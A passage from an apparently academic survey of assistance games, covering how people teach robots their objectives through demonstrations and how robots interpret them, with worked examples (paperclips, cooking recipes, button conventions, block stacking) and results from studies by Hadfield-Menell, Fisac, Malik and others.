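At θ = 0.49, teaching raises the total by about 9%. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total by only 0.4%, from 69.0 to about 69.27. The average gain is small because the person changes their choice only when θ is inside the band, which covers 11% of the possible values. Within the band, the gain falls from 5 at the centre to zero at the edges, averaging 2.5. Multiplying that by 11% gives an overall gain of about 0.27.

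There is also very little left to teach. Here are the averages for four cases:

| Robot | Person | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that θ is 0.5 | Literal | 51.50 |
| Learns from the person's choice | Literal | 69.00 |
| Learns from the person's choice | Pedagogic | 69.27 |
| Knows the true θ | Literal | 69.28 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the robot paying attention to the person at all, which adds 17.5. The robot can already learn from a literal choice which item the person prefers, and that is all it needs to know unless the preference is very weak. Teaching then recovers about 98% of the remaining benefit.

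The robot in the first row has a fixed objective and makes 50 of each item whatever it sees, so the person might as well make whichever two items they prefer. At θ = 0.49 that means two staples, the choice the pedagogic person rejected. A robot certain of a less central value of θ would do worse. If it took θ to be 0.9, it would always make 90 paperclips, for an average total of 46.5.

A person can also signal too readily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the robot's inference with someone who makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ is in the middle third of its range. A robot that sees two staples from this person acts as if θ were 1/6. The robot interprets this person perfectly, but the pair averages 68.1, less than the literal pair. At θ = 0.4, for instance, making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples would have led to 55.2.

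A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the person and the robot having different options. In this example it does. The person makes two items either way, but the robot makes 100 if it splits its work and 90 if it specializes. If the robot could make 100 of one kind, the totals would be 102(1 − θ), 51 and 102θ, and making one of each would never be the person's better choice. If the person had the robot's options instead, a literal person would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and the robot could copy them. The person has a reason to teach when their own best choice differs from the choice they would want the robot to make.

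### What follows for expert demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some apprenticeship games, a person's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. The proof needs only one example, and it doesn't show how common such games are or how much the person gains. They also predict that experienced users will choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, which only experiments with people can test. They warn designers that a robot that assumes expert demonstrations gives its users a reason to break that assumption. Breaking it does no harm in the paperclips example because the robot's response stays the same, but it may with other robots.

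The theorem also gives the two players no way to find the equilibrium. The paperclips game has a second equilibrium with the meanings reversed, in which the robot answers two paperclips with 90 staples and two staples with 90 paperclips. Someone who wants staples should then make two paperclips, because the robot's 90 items matter far more than their own two. If people do this, the robot's response is the right one. This pair of strategies averages about 68.3, roughly one less than the natural pair, because the person keeps making the items they don't want. The score drops much further if the two players follow different conventions. With θ at 0.2, a person who uses the reversed code with a robot that uses the natural one gets 18.4, instead of the 73.6 they would get if both used the natural code.

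Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses another apprenticeship game to prove that an equilibrium can fall short of the best possible pair of strategies. A person demonstrates a route through terrain where several routes are equally good and none reveals what the person thinks of lava. The robot must later choose between a place with lava and one without, and the person is equally likely to want lava or to want to avoid it. If the person picks among the routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. The person then has no reason to pick differently, because the robot doesn't treat the route as a message. If both took one route to mean "lava is good" and another to mean "lava is bad", the robot would always choose correctly, and the demonstration would be just as good. But nothing about the routes suggests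 which should have which meaning.

The 2016 paper left open how two independent players reach an equilibrium. The algorithms from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues partly answer this question, because the person and the assistant each learn separately over many rounds. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall below the 63% mark shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten thousand times as many rounds.

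### A path past both good spots

The paperclips game is small enough to solve by checking every possibility. For a task closer to robotics, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid on which a person steers a robot for the first half of the time and the robot moves by itself for the second half. The reward depends on 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the grid and fading with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the person knows θ, which is now a list of weights between −1 and 1 that determine whether each area is worth visiting or avoiding.

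The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. It adds up how much of each feature the demonstrated path collected, then looks for reward weights that give the same expected totals. An expert heads straight for the best spot on the grid and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is but little else, even if there is a second good spot nearby.

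The instructive demonstrator takes advantage of the way the robot matches totals. It chooses the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the path's reward, where φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path. The second term penalizes the path for missing the target φ_θ, the list of totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. The parameter η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to come closer to the target. Suppose the robot would expect someone with the true weights to spend 70% of their time near one spot and 30% near another, averaged over the paths they might take. The expert spends all its time at the first spot, which suggests that the second is worth little. The instructive demonstrator divides its time between the two so that its single path comes closer to the average.

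Ideally, the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses by acting on the wrong weights. This loss is called regret. It is expensive to compute, so the demonstrator uses the squared distance in its place, and the researchers used regret to judge the results. They drew 500 objectives at random for each test and gave both demonstrators the same ones:

| Average result | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
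|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Squared error in the inferred weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. The robot can learn about several places from one good path, whereas it learns mostly about one from the expert's path. With 10 features, the robot acted much better even though its estimate of the weights hardly improved. The demonstration must have corrected the weights that affected where the robot went and left many of the others wrong. That is fine while the robot stays in a similar environment, but the remaining errors could matter elsewhere.

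The experiment is also relevant to the reviewer's question about different options. The person and the robot have the same moves, but Hadfield-Menell says the robot starts the second phase from a random place, so copying the person's path wouldn't be enough.

The demonstrators were all simulated, and the same reviewer complained that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used no real data. The instructive demonstrator knows its weights exactly and can compute what the robot will infer, which would be hard for a person using a joystick. The table also reports regret only for the second phase, so it leaves out any reward the demonstrator gave up while teaching. Another reviewer asked whether the expert did badly because it gave only one demonstration. This is probably part of the explanation, since experts starting from several places would together visit more of the grid. Teaching is most useful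 when the person has time for only a few demonstrations.

Later researchers looked for better demonstrations and for ways to learn more from them. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents an efficient algorithm for computing the best teaching demonstrations. It also describes a learner that takes into account that a teacher chose its examples, instead of treating them as independent samples of behaviour. With a good teacher, this learner needs less data than a standard learner does.

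### Why the robot should expect some noise

Hadfield-Menell also varied β, which here sets how reliably the robot expects the demonstrator to choose good paths. Regret from instructive demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values of β. If β is close to zero, the robot expects random movement, so it learns nothing from any path. If β is very high, the robot expects perfect choices, and because many objectives have the same perfect path, the demonstrator cannot show it which one is true.

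Suppose the person chooses many times before the robot's turn. A perfect literal person makes two staples every time, whether θ is 0.1 or 0.4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 makes two staples 80% of the time if θ is 0.1 but only 47% of the time if θ is 0.4. A robot that expects this kind of noise can use the proportions to estimate how strong the preference is. A teacher can then produce the right proportions on purpose.

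In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show that real noise can help for the same reason. They prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour sometimes reveals something about the reward when perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. They also simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the demonstrations were 30 steps long, a robot that knew the person's β learned more from someone with β = 10 than from someone who never made a mistake. But when the simulated people had a systematic bias and the robot modelled it as random noise, its estimate was sometimes worse than its prior.

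The robot on the grid also has the wrong model, because it expects a noisy person and gets a careful teacher. This does no harm, since the teacher picks a path to suit the robot's model, but the teacher has to know that model. Suppose someone with θ = 0.4 believes the robot expects β = 2, and so teaches it by making two staples 47% of the time, one of each 32% of the time and two paperclips 21% of the time. If the robot actually expects β = 10, it will infer from these proportions that θ is 0.48 and make 50 of each. That is worth 50 to this person, when 90 staples would have been worth 54.

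## Cooking an unnamed recipe: teaching and interpretation in equilibrium

Fisac and colleagues, and later Malik and colleagues, computed how a person and a robot should cook together when the robot has to work out the recipe from what the person does. Unlike in the paperclips game, where the person teaches once and the robot then works alone, here the two work side by side. Each thing the person prepares both advances the meal and gives the robot information about the recipe, which it can respond to at the next step.

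### Doing nothing to ask for a sandwich

Malik and colleagues solve the game with the sandwich (two bread, one meat) and the soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In their solution, when the pair has two steps (four moves in all), the robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. At the same time, a person who wants soup makes tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing.

Doing nothing would waste time if the person were making a sandwich alone. Here, it lets the robot infer that the person doesn't want soup, because anyone who did would have made tomatoes. The pair can still finish the sandwich, since it needs three units and they have four moves.

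A literal person chooses at random among the ingredients the recipe needs: bread or meat for a sandwich, and bread, meat or tomatoes for soup. If the robot sees the person make bread, its belief that the person wants a sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%, but it has to choose what to make now. The sandwich needs one more unit of bread, while the soup needs two units of tomatoes, one from each player. The robot makes bread, so a person who wanted soup doesn't get it. In simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always prepared the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

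Which signal the person should choose depends on how the robot will respond. Suppose the robot plans to follow tomatoes with tomatoes, to follow bread or nothing with bread, and to do nothing if the person makes meat. The person can then work out what each opening move will earn by the end of the second step:

| Person's first move | If they want soup | If they want a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
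| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |

Making more meat earns nothing, because the robot has just made some and neither recipe takes two units. A person who wants soup should therefore make tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich can either make bread or wait. Malik and colleagues say the person waits because an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot. That is true if the robot expects a literal person. But a robot that knows people who want soup always start with tomatoes would understand bread just as well as waiting, so the game has at least two optimal solutions, which use different signals for a sandwich.

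In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person and a robot cook together, and the person can signal that they want soup by waiting. The soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach, and the salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes that they want salad. At the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot concludes that they want soup and finishes it. A literal robot sees the same actions but never infers that they want soup.

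### How the wait gets its meaning

A simplified version of the soup-and-salad game, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, shows why the two robots disagree. The tomatoes and toast are under way, and the robot thinks soup is 20% likely and salad 80%. The person either adds spinach, which ruins the soup, or waits. The robot then finishes the meal it thinks more likely, adding any missing spinach if that meal is salad. The right meal earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, so they choose a right option over a wrong one 88% of the time.

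The literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. On that assumption, someone who wants salad has no reason to prefer either move, because the robot would add the spinach anyway. They would wait half the time, while someone who wants soup would wait 88% of the time. Seeing the person wait raises the probability the robot assigns to soup from 20% to only 31%, so it makes salad.

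The pragmatic robot assumes that the person expects a wait to lead to soup. Someone who wants salad would then not get it by waiting, so they wait only 12% of the time. A wait now raises the robot's belief that the person wants soup to 65%, and the robot makes soup, as the person expected. People who want salad add spinach because the robot would take a wait to mean soup, and the robot can interpret a wait that way because people who want salad add spinach.

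Fisac and colleagues write this loop as four rules. Here *s* is the state of the kitchen, *b* is the robot's belief, and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, which moves first. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula:

P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ))

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the person's choice rule as the likelihood:

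*b*′(θ) ∝ P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) · *b*(θ)

The robot doesn't know θ, so it chooses the action with the highest average value, taken over the objectives it thinks possible and the actions the person might choose in reply:

*a*ᴿ maximizes Σ_θ *b*(θ) · Σ_*a*ᴴ P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) · Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

Finally, a recursion gives the value Q of a pair of actions as the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows:

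Q(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) = *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q(*s*′, *b*′, *a*ᴴ′, *a*ᴿ′; θ)]

E is an average over what might happen next, and the marks (′) denote the next step's state, belief and actions. The players choose those actions by the same rules. To work out the value of waiting, the person needs to know *b*′, the belief that waiting will produce. But *b*′ depends on how likely people with each objective are to wait, which depends on the value of waiting. A solution, called a fixed point, is a set of values and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call this one a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They solve the game backwards from the last step, where there is no future to consider, and find a fixed point at each earlier step.

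The cut-down game has another fixed point, in which the robot makes salad after a wait. The person then gets salad whatever they do, so people who want soup and people who want salad both wait half the time. A wait therefore leaves the robot's belief that the person wants soup at 20%, and salad is still its best choice. This pair makes the right meal 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the pair that uses the signal.

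The signal works only if the person is reliable enough to overcome the robot's initial belief. A wait makes soup the more likely meal only if the robot's initial belief in soup is above 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β)), which is 27% at β = 1, 12% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 5. At β = 5, where the person rarely makes mistakes, one wait can overturn a 99% belief in salad. Waiting has no effect on a fixed-objective robot that is certain of salad, so a person who wants soup from that robot may as well add the spinach.

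### From classroom to kitchen

Fisac and colleagues adapted the loop from a model of how people teach each other. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows a concept *h* and chooses an example *d*, and a learner who has to infer *h*:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) · P(*h*)

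The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right concept, and α sets how strongly. The learner applies Bayes' rule, assuming that a teacher chose the example.

One way to solve the two equations is to start with a guess about the teacher and apply them in turn until the results stop changing. Suppose a teacher has to convey "sandwich" or "soup" by pointing to one ingredient, with α = 1. The starting guess is that the teacher picks an ingredient in the recipe at random, and so points to tomatoes for soup a third of the time. A learner who expects this and sees the teacher point to bread assigns a 60% probability to the sandwich. A teacher who expects that learner points to tomatoes for soup 56% of the time, which raises the learner's probability of a sandwich after bread to 69%. Repeating these steps brings the teacher's figure to 67% and the learner's to 75%, where they stay.

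In an experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 73 students played a game in which the concept was a rectangle on a board. Eighteen of them acted as teachers and marked points as inside or outside the rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the boundary. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. None of them had a real partner, so the experiment tests whether people reason as the model predicts when they imagine a teacher or a learner, but not whether two people arrive at the same solution together.

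The cooking game changes what the teacher wants. The classroom model raises the learner's belief to the power α, which is the same as taking exp(α · log P_learner(*h* | *d*)), so its teacher is Boltzmann-rational and values only the logarithm of the learner's belief. Fisac and colleagues replace that logarithm with Q, the value of the action for the meal, so the person teaches only when that helps the cooking. If the soup already has the two units of tomatoes it needs, a third would still be the clearest sign of soup, so the classroom teacher would point to it, but the cook wouldn't add it because it would spoil the soup.

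### Reducing two players to one

The robot could reason about what the person thinks it believes, the person could reason about that, and so on for ever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players. The coordinator sees everything both players know: the state of the kitchen, what each has done so far, and the robot's belief. It doesn't see θ. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup, and do nothing if you want a sandwich". It then watches what the person does and updates the robot's belief.

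This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. Planning for two players who each have private information is far harder in general, and the known general algorithms take doubly exponential time. An assistance game avoids the worst of this difficulty because its only private information is θ, which never changes. The hidden state is the state of the kitchen together with θ, so there are |*S*| × |Θ| possibilities, the number of kitchen states times the number of possible values of θ.

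Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that the robot's belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning it summarizes everything useful in the history. If two histories leave the same ingredients on the counter and the same belief about the recipe, the robot can act the same way after both. With two possible recipes, the robot can store all it needs to remember about the person's behaviour as one number.

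The trouble is the number of rules. A rule names one action for each possible objective, so there are |*A*ᴴ|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator has to pair each one with each action of the robot:

number of choices per step = |*A*ᴴ|^|Θ| × |*A*ᴿ|

With three ingredients, each player has four actions, including doing nothing. That gives 4² × 4 = 64 choices per step for two recipes, 1,024 for four, and 16,384 for six. A planner also has to consider the choices at every later step.

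Malik and colleagues improved the Bellman update, the planning step that computes the value of acting now from the values already computed for later. Their planner chooses only the robot's action and works out the person's reply, so with four recipes it has 4 choices to consider instead of 1,024. When the planner reaches a given step, it already has candidate plans for the robot that include a response to everything the person might do. For each plan, it calculates how much each of the person's actions would earn under each objective, as in the soup-and-sandwich table above. It then picks the best action for soup and the best action for a sandwich separately, without trying every combination.

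This loses nothing, because the person's choice under one objective doesn't affect what they could earn under another. The robot will follow tomatoes with the same response whoever made them. So the best rule simply takes the best action in each column:

max over rules δ of Σ_θ *b*(θ) · Q(δ(θ); θ) = Σ_θ *b*(θ) · max over actions *a* of Q(*a*; θ)

With four recipes, the left side requires comparing 256 rules and the right side only 16 values. The planner does this for every plan the robot might follow and keeps the best one, so it never discards the optimal pair.

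The new update also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. A coordinator's rule only works for someone who always follows it. Once the planner has the value of each action, it can assign a probability to every action instead of assuming the person will take the best one. The probabilities can come from the Boltzmann formula or any other model in which they depend only on the values.

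Malik and colleagues timed both versions of the exact method on a kitchen with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Ordinary update | Improved update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the improved version was about 3,500 times faster. With a third ingredient, the ordinary version did not finish within two hours, while the improved one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also used the update in approximate methods. One found the best possible solution with seven ingredients in an hour, while the ordinary version found nothing of value with five.

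They also tried a task in which a scientist steers a Mars rover during working hours and the rover moves by itself the rest of the time. Only the scientist knows which types of rock are worth sampling. On a five-by-five grid with two moves per turn for each player, the improved method found the best policy within two hours, while two existing methods ran out of memory almost immediately.

Planning is still hard in general, because POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for problems in that class. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that even after the exponential saving, planning over beliefs is too slow to do while a robot is working, and they look instead for games that one round of best responses can solve.

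### How often the right meal came out

Fisac and colleagues computed how often the right meal would come out in games with four recipes, where the robot begins with no idea which one the person wants:

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

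At β = 1, the person's choices are so noisy that the robot can infer little from them, and neither pair does well. As the person becomes more reliable, the pedagogic pair gains an advantage, and at β = 5 it succeeds more than twice as often as the other pair. Even when a literal person never makes a mistake, the robot makes the wrong meal 29% of the time, because several recipes call for the same ingredients.

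These figures change the person and the robot together, so they don't show which of the two is responsible for the improvement. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. Each row below is a kind of simulated person, and each column is the kind of person the robot expected:

| Actual person | Expects a perfect teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a perfect literal person | Expects a noisy literal person |
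|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, perfect | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's expectations. A robot that expected a perfect literal person did as well with a pedagogic person as the pragmatic robots did. Mistakes also did less harm when the person was pedagogic. Averaged over the four robots, they reduced success from 94% to 91% for pedagogic people and from 70% to 41% for literal people. A larger experiment with ten kinds of people, including some who occasionally chose at random and some who were biased towards waiting, gave similar results.

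This seems to conflict with the soup-and-salad example, where the person did the same thing in both cases and only the pragmatic robot succeeded. The results probably differ because teaching can work in two ways. Making tomatoes rules out the sandwich for any robot that knows the recipes, while waiting works only if the robot considers what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. In the four-recipe kitchen, the teachers seem to have relied mostly on actions that a literal robot could also understand. Robots that expected a noisy literal person did worse with teachers, presumably because they attributed informative choices to chance.

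The bottom row also shows that a robot does worse when it mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. When the person was literal and noisy, a robot that expected a teacher got the meal right 36% or 41% of the time, compared with 48% for a robot with the correct model.

Malik and colleagues then asked 12 people to cook with a virtual robot on a screen. Each task had three ingredients and two steps, and the robot moved first in each step. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five, and for each number, each person did one task with a pragmatic robot and one with a literal robot. The experimenter told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would only watch.

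Across all tasks, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot was clearly better with five. When there are few recipes, interpreting the person's actions may not help much. If the only choices were soup and a sandwich, for instance, a robot would never have to find out which one the person wanted. It could make meat and then bread every time, and a person who knew this could add whatever else the meal needed.

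Ten of the twelve people preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If people did teach both robots, the difference with five recipes, unlike in the simulations, came from how the robots interpreted people's actions.

Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. The result for five recipes rests on 12 attempts with each robot. Ten of the participants were men, and ten had a technical background. Knowing which robot was the "student" could have influenced how participants cooked and how they rated the robots. The task had only two steps to plan, which made teaching about as easy as it could be.

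### Which button means which object

The four rules don't tie an action to its natural meaning, so the red and blue buttons can stand for the red and blue objects either way round. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either object, the right one is worth 1, and β is 2. If both players use the same pairing, natural or reversed, the robot fetches the right object 88% of the time. If the robot ignores the buttons, it fetches the right object 50% of the time. If they use opposite pairings, the robot is right only when the person presses the wrong button by mistake, which happens 12% of the time.

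The number of pairings grows quickly. Ten buttons and ten objects can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, all equally good if both players use the same one. The coordinator doesn't solve the problem of how the players would settle on one, because it hands out the rules before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an optimal pair is the best the two players can do if they can coordinate perfectly before the person learns the objective.

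Shafto and colleagues face the same problem, because their equations usually have several solutions. In the pointing example, another solution has the teacher always point to tomatoes for soup, and the learner is never wrong. To get a single answer, they start the loop from a teacher who picks true examples at random. In the kitchen, a natural starting point is that people prepare what the recipe needs, which favours tomatoes as a sign of soup.

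The buttons have no such starting point. If the robot begins by assuming that people press at random, it learns nothing from either button, the person has no reason to prefer one, and neither the robot nor the person changes behavior in later rounds. A slight tendency breaks the tie. If 51% of people who want the blue object press the blue button, the robot should fetch blue when it sees blue. That gives people a reason to press blue 88% of the time, which establishes the natural pairing in one round.

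However, the teacher and learner have to start from the same place. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, treat the starting point as a convention they already share, which the loop turns into a more effective one. They score communication by the average probability that the learner infers what the teacher meant. Suppose there are two concepts and the teacher uses a fixed code. A learner who shares that code scores 1, a learner with the reverse code scores 0, and a learner who can't tell the concepts apart scores ½.

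In the kitchen, the task rules out many codes. Tomatoes can't mean a sandwich, because they would spoil it. The choice of code is more arbitrary when the signal has no downside, as with a button, or with bread and waiting in the soup-and-sandwich game. For these cases, Fisac and colleagues point to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to converge on a focal point, an option that stands out. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 will often say 1, 50 or 100. Similarly, most people would expect a blue button to fetch the blue object.

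Focal points depend on features that have a meaning outside the game, as *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out. The colours of the buttons and objects are such features. If both buttons were the same grey, no pairing would stand out. Players from different backgrounds may also find different things obvious. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models two sets of questions from an earlier study, one answered by people in Amsterdam and the other by people in Nottingham. The aim was to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. On the Amsterdam questions, the models agreed with each other about as often as people did, but on the Nottingham questions, people agreed clearly more often.

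The models tended to rely on cues such as the order of the options or which one was in the middle, whereas people used cultural associations. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help, but telling them to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to the human level or above. The main results come from open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss-120B. These results measure how often models agree with each other and how often people agree with each other, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model would choose what a person would.

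People rely on what stands out, but they also teach each other conventions. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied the card game Hanabi, in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. They calculated how often a play should fail if players took every hint literally. Human players failed 26 percentage points less often than that.

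The researchers made the same comparison for five levels of trained agents. The lowest level learned to read hints only literally, and each higher level could use the level below to interpret its partner. The gap rose from 1.6 points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest. A gap doesn't measure skill, since the highest level outscored the average human game. It also doesn't reflect convention alone, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

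People and agents differed most on hints that touch one card but point to another. When people played a card straight after a colour hint to a different card, they beat the literal prediction by 61 points. The highest-level agents rarely made such plays, and beat the prediction by 14 points when they did. The human games came from an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. A fifth round of reasoning about the partner didn't lead the agents to the same conventions.

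A robot can teach its convention too. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022), people used a joystick to show a robot arm which of two objects they wanted. Pushing straight towards a notepad is ambiguous if a marker lies beside it, so the robot might use "up" for the notepad and "down" for the marker, or the reverse. Jonnavittula and Losey treat these codes as different solutions of an assistance game. Each side now has private information, because the person knows the task and the robot knows the code.

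The robot guesses what the person wants and moves the arm in the direction that would have signalled it most clearly. Someone who copies the movement next time will be using the robot's code. The movement also has to help with the current task, so Jonnavittula and Losey limit how much value the robot may give up for the lesson. In their analysis, if a person has to find the code by trial and error, the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the robot demonstrates the code and the person explores and copies it, the expected number of mistakes stops growing.

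They tested this on 27 people in three groups of nine. One group saw the demonstrations, one read written descriptions of the code, and one had to discover the code themselves. The code rewarded exaggerated pushes, such as aiming to the outer side of an object to avoid suggesting its neighbour. The demonstration group was the most likely to finish the task with fewer joystick inputs than average. Its advantage over the group that read descriptions was significant for two of the three arrangements of objects. The demonstration group also did best with a deliberately odd code, in which small side-to-side movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "reach for the soup can".

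Eight of the nine people who saw the demonstrations learned the code after one or two attempts. The ninth took the robot's movements for interference and pushed the other way to cancel them. When the objects moved to new positions, people in all three groups signalled only 2% to 4% more clearly than they had at the start. But the robot wasn't helping in that part of the study and simply went where they steered it, so they had little reason to signal.

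## Building one of two shapes: when one action settles the goal

The planners for the cooking games have to look ahead through every belief the robot might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games where a much shorter calculation gives the same answer. In their example, which resembles Tetris, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place, either beside the stack or on top of it. The person goes first. Only the person knows whether they are building the low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or the tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

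Each correct placement earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. If the person wants the low shape, the scores are:

| | Robot places at the side | Robot places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person places at the side | 2 | 0 |
| Person places on top | 0 | −2 |

If the person wants the tall shape, they are:

| | Robot places at the side | Robot places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person places at the side | 0 | 2 |
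| Person places on top | 2 | 0 |

### What a side placement can tell a literal robot

Someone building the low shape alone has to put the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone can start with either block, so a literal robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If the robot's belief in the low shape is *b* and it sees a side placement, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the low shape = *b* ÷ (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*)

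A belief of 0.2 rises to 0.33 at most, and only if the robot assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the robot allows for mistakes, a side placement is slightly weaker evidence, because someone who wants the low shape might have put the block on top by accident. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that there is such a limit whenever an action is among the best for two goals. If *k* actions are equally good for the true goal and *m* for the other one, a belief of *b* in the true goal can't rise above *mb*/(*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)).

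The ceiling matters because it can lead the robot to place its block in the wrong spot. If its belief in the low shape is now *p*, it expects to score 2*p* from a side placement and 2(1 − *p*) from a top placement, so it chooses the side only if *p* is above ½. That requires a starting belief *b* above ⅓. With a lower starting belief, the robot answers a side placement by putting its own block on top, and a person who wanted the low shape scores 0 instead of 2. Starting on top doesn't help, because the robot would then be sure of the tall shape and place its block at the side, which also scores 0. In the kitchen, a person who taught did well even with a literal robot, but here neither first move gets them the low shape.

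The exact ceiling depends on how the robot counts the person's options. If it treated the left and right sides of the stack as separate placements but counted mirror-image shapes as the same, it would expect someone building the tall shape to choose a side two times in three. The ceiling for a starting belief of 0.2 would then fall to 0.27, and the robot would build the low shape only if its starting belief were above 0.4. It is awkward for a model of people to make different predictions about the same blocks depending on how the options are counted.

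People don't seem to count similar options separately. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked 80 people online to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did. A model that lets similar routes share their probability predicted 47.5%, not significantly different from the actual result. The block game avoids the problem by having only one side placement.

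### Four levels of reasoning

Fisac and colleagues looked for a fixed point, where the person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation of it agree. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop after four levels:

- Level 0 is a person who builds as if alone.
- Level 1 is a literal robot, which interprets the person as level 0.
- Level 2 is a pedagogic person, who chooses with the literal robot's response in mind.
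- Level 3 is a pragmatic robot, which interprets the person as level 2.

If the literal robot always takes its best action, the climb gets stuck at level 2. With a starting belief of 0.2, someone who wants the low shape scores 0 wherever they put their block, and someone who wants the tall shape scores 2 either way, because the robot supplies whichever block is missing. Neither has a reason to prefer one placement, so a robot that tried to interpret their choice would learn nothing.

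The way out is for the person at level 2 to imagine a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. The robot gets its own Boltzmann parameter, βᴿ. With βᴿ at 1 and a starting belief of 0.2, the expected scores are:

| Person places | Chance that the robot then places at the side | Score if the person wants the low shape | Score if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
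| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

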